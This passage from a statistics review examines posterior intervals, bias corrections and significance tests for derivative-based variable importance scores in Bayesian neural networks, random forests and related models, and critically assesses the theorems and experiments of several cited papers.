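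The full posterior distribution of $\nu$ can distinguish predictors that have the same posterior mean. Suppose predictors A and B both have constant slopes. A's slope has a posterior mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B's has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior mean of $\nu$ is 1.01 for both, but the probability that $\nu$ exceeds a threshold of 0.5 is 48% for A and 99.8% for B. Deng and colleagues recommend plotting this probability against the threshold.

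Deng and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if the model's posterior converges to the true function, the posterior of $\nu_d$ converges to the true score at least as fast. It assumes that differentiation can enlarge the functions in the model's class by at most a fixed factor. They argue that common models meet this condition because their slopes are bounded. Bounded slopes seem insufficient, because every wave $\sin(kx)$ has a bounded slope, but differentiation enlarges it by a factor of $k$, so no fixed factor covers every $k$. A fixed set of smooth features does have a largest factor, though that factor can grow as the analyst adds features.

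The second theorem concerns the width of the posterior. With $n$ cases, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and true function $f_0$,

$$\sqrt{n}\left(\nu_d(f) - \nu_d(f_0)\right) \to \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; 4\sigma^2\|H_d f_0\|_n^2\right),$$

where $H_d$ is the operator for which $\nu_d(f) = \tfrac1n f^\top H_d f$. Deng and colleagues conclude that 95% credible intervals contain the true score 95% of the time in large samples. However, $H_d f_0$ is zero for a predictor with no effect, so the limiting distribution has no width in the case that matters most for excluding predictors. The theorem also requires the number of independent directions among the derivatives to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. One of the models in their experiments has $\sqrt n\log n$ features, or about 218 for 1,000 cases, and so does not appear to meet this condition.

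### Tree ensembles

The framework also works for random forests, whose ordinary derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Each leaf of a tree becomes a feature that is 1 for the cases in that leaf and 0 for all others. For continuous predictors, Deng and colleagues replace each jump at a threshold $a$ with the smooth curve $1/(1 + e^{-c(x-a)})$, setting $c = 1$. They use the difference between the two predictions for yes/no predictors. If a continuous predictor is standardised, the curve rises only from 0.27 to 0.73 between one standard deviation below the threshold and one above, so the score describes a heavily smoothed version of the forest.

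They tested how well the posterior mean of $\nu_d$ distinguished five relevant predictors from irrelevant ones. Some predictors were artificial and others came from census and medical data, but the outcomes were always simulated. The table shows areas under the ROC curve for one type of function with 100 predictors and 100 cases. Each area is the chance that a relevant predictor scores higher than an irrelevant one. Impurity, the usual importance score for forests, measures how much splits on a predictor reduce the error. BART is a Bayesian model that also represents uncertainty about the trees.

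| Predictors | Mean squared derivative | Impurity | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, continuous | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Artificial, some yes/no | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Census | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Heart disease | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Heart attacks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The derivative score performed best on four of the five datasets, all of which include categorical predictors. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how it treats those predictors. Its performance also depends on how well the model predicts. When Deng and colleagues applied the same measure to an approximate Gaussian process that predicted poorly on the artificial data, it never exceeded 0.71 on these five datasets, even with 1,000 cases. They did not test the plug-in version of $\nu_d$ on the same models, so the experiments do not show whether adding the variance helped. The rankings also do not test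 whether the intervals have the right coverage.

The intervals leave out uncertainty about the features, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. If no tree splits on a predictor, none of the features depends on it. Its score is then exactly 0 in every draw and its interval has zero width, even if another forest trained on the same data would have used that predictor.

### Intervals that never include zero

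$\nu_d$ is positive in nearly every draw, as the EAH is in the tests for interactions, so its interval normally excludes zero even if the predictor has no effect.

Suppose a regression coefficient is truly 0 and its estimate has a standard error of 1. Over repeated samples, the squared estimate averages 1, so it is biased upward. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of the squared coefficient adds the variance of 1 to the squared estimate, so it averages 2. Subtracting the variance instead would give an unbiased estimate. Adding the variance is appropriate when averaging over plausible values of the coefficient, but not when testing whether it is zero.

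Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore subtracts an estimate of the bias from each draw of $\nu_d$ and selects a predictor if its interval then excludes zero. The intervals are simultaneous, meaning they account for all predictors together. Without this adjustment for multiple predictors, 100 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false positive.

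Liu tested the method on simulated data with five relevant predictors, measuring accuracy by the F1 score. With 200 predictors and 250 cases, his method scored 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a test based on random forests. With 500 cases, the scores were 0.92 and 0.70. With 25 predictors and 250 cases, his method scored 0.90, while three simpler methods each scored 1.00. The true functions were small neural networks, which may have helped the network methods.

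Liu also proves that the intervals have the right coverage in large samples if the network can represent the true function and the noise level is known. But as in the theorem by Deng and colleagues, the limiting distribution has zero width for a predictor with no effect. Subtracting the bias centers the interval correctly, but the theorem does not establish how often the method would wrongly select such a predictor.

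### What the spread represents

For a Bayesian neural network, an analyst can draw many settings of the weights, compute the derivative score for each and take the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. Ensembles and bootstraps produce similar-looking intervals with different meanings. An ensemble's interval shows how much the score varies when the model is retrained on the same data from different random starting points, while a bootstrap's shows how much it varies when the model is refitted to resampled versions of the data.

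The table gives the standard deviation of the first tape measure's slope in the linear regression from the start of this section.

| How the analyst gets the spread | Standard deviation | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Average one fitted model over different cases | 0 | that model's average slope in the wider population |
| Draw from the posterior | about 2.2 | the true function, if the model and prior are adequate |
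| Retrain on the same data | 0 | variation due to random training |
| Bootstrap the cases | about 2.2 | variation between samples |

Least squares always gives the same coefficients for the same data, so retraining produces no spread even though the slope is highly uncertain. A neural network's slope would vary between training runs, but even if the runs agreed, a new sample could give a different slope. A bootstrap that also changes the network's starting weights includes the variation from both sampling and training.

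None of these intervals corrects for a model of the wrong form. If the true function is $x^2$ and the cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true EAD is 1. A straight line fitted to many such cases would have a slope near 0 in almost every bootstrap sample, so the interval for the EAD would be narrow, close to 0, and exclude the true value.

An analyst can sometimes approximate the spread with a formula instead of refitting the model or drawing from a posterior. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) compares analytical and empirical estimators of this spread for explanations. The standard analytical approach assumes that the explanation changes linearly with the uncertain quantity, which fails at a kink. The earlier example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, has a kink near (1, 0.99), where the gradient is (1, 0). If each input has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.05,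 the gradient becomes (0, 1) in about 44% of noisy copies. The linear formula still gives a spread of zero, because the second derivatives are zero at (1, 0.99).

### Significance tests

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, test the hypothesis that the mean squared derivative of the true regression function is zero for a given predictor. They fit a neural network, compute its $\nu_d$ and work out how large this value would typically be if the predictor had no effect. The normal approximation fails in that case, so they use a second-order expansion. The resulting large-sample distribution is a mixture of chi-square distributions, which are distributions of squared Gaussian variables.

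The test needs no refitting, but the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose size must grow with the data at a suitable rate. If these conditions hold, a rejection is evidence about the true function and not only about the fitted network.

Horel and Giesecke simulated 250 datasets with seven relevant predictors and one irrelevant predictor. Their test always detected the relevant predictors, whereas an ordinary linear regression reliably found only the one with a linear effect. For the irrelevant predictor, the false-positive rate should have been 5%. It was 35% when they calculated the limiting distribution from a truncated series, and 0% when they approximated it with 500 random networks. The 0% rate means the test was stricter than intended, although the researchers describe this result as perfect. The task was also easy because each dataset had 100,000 cases and almost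 no noise. In one fitted network, the weakest relevant predictor scored about 2,400 times as high as the irrelevant one. The test might miss weak effects in smaller samples.

Other tests use the same null hypothesis but avoid this calculation. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) uses permutations because the distribution of the derivative is hard to derive. It has one test for any association and another for nonlinear association, in which the derivative is not constant. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) uses a likelihood ratio that approximately follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, and applies it to genetic data.

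With a lot of data, even tiny slopes become significant. Horel and Giesecke applied their test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, and found 64 of the 68 predictors significant. The previous sale price, with a score of 1.64, and the home's floor area, with a score of 0.057, both passed. The analyst would still need to compare the sizes of the scores to decide which of the 64 matter.
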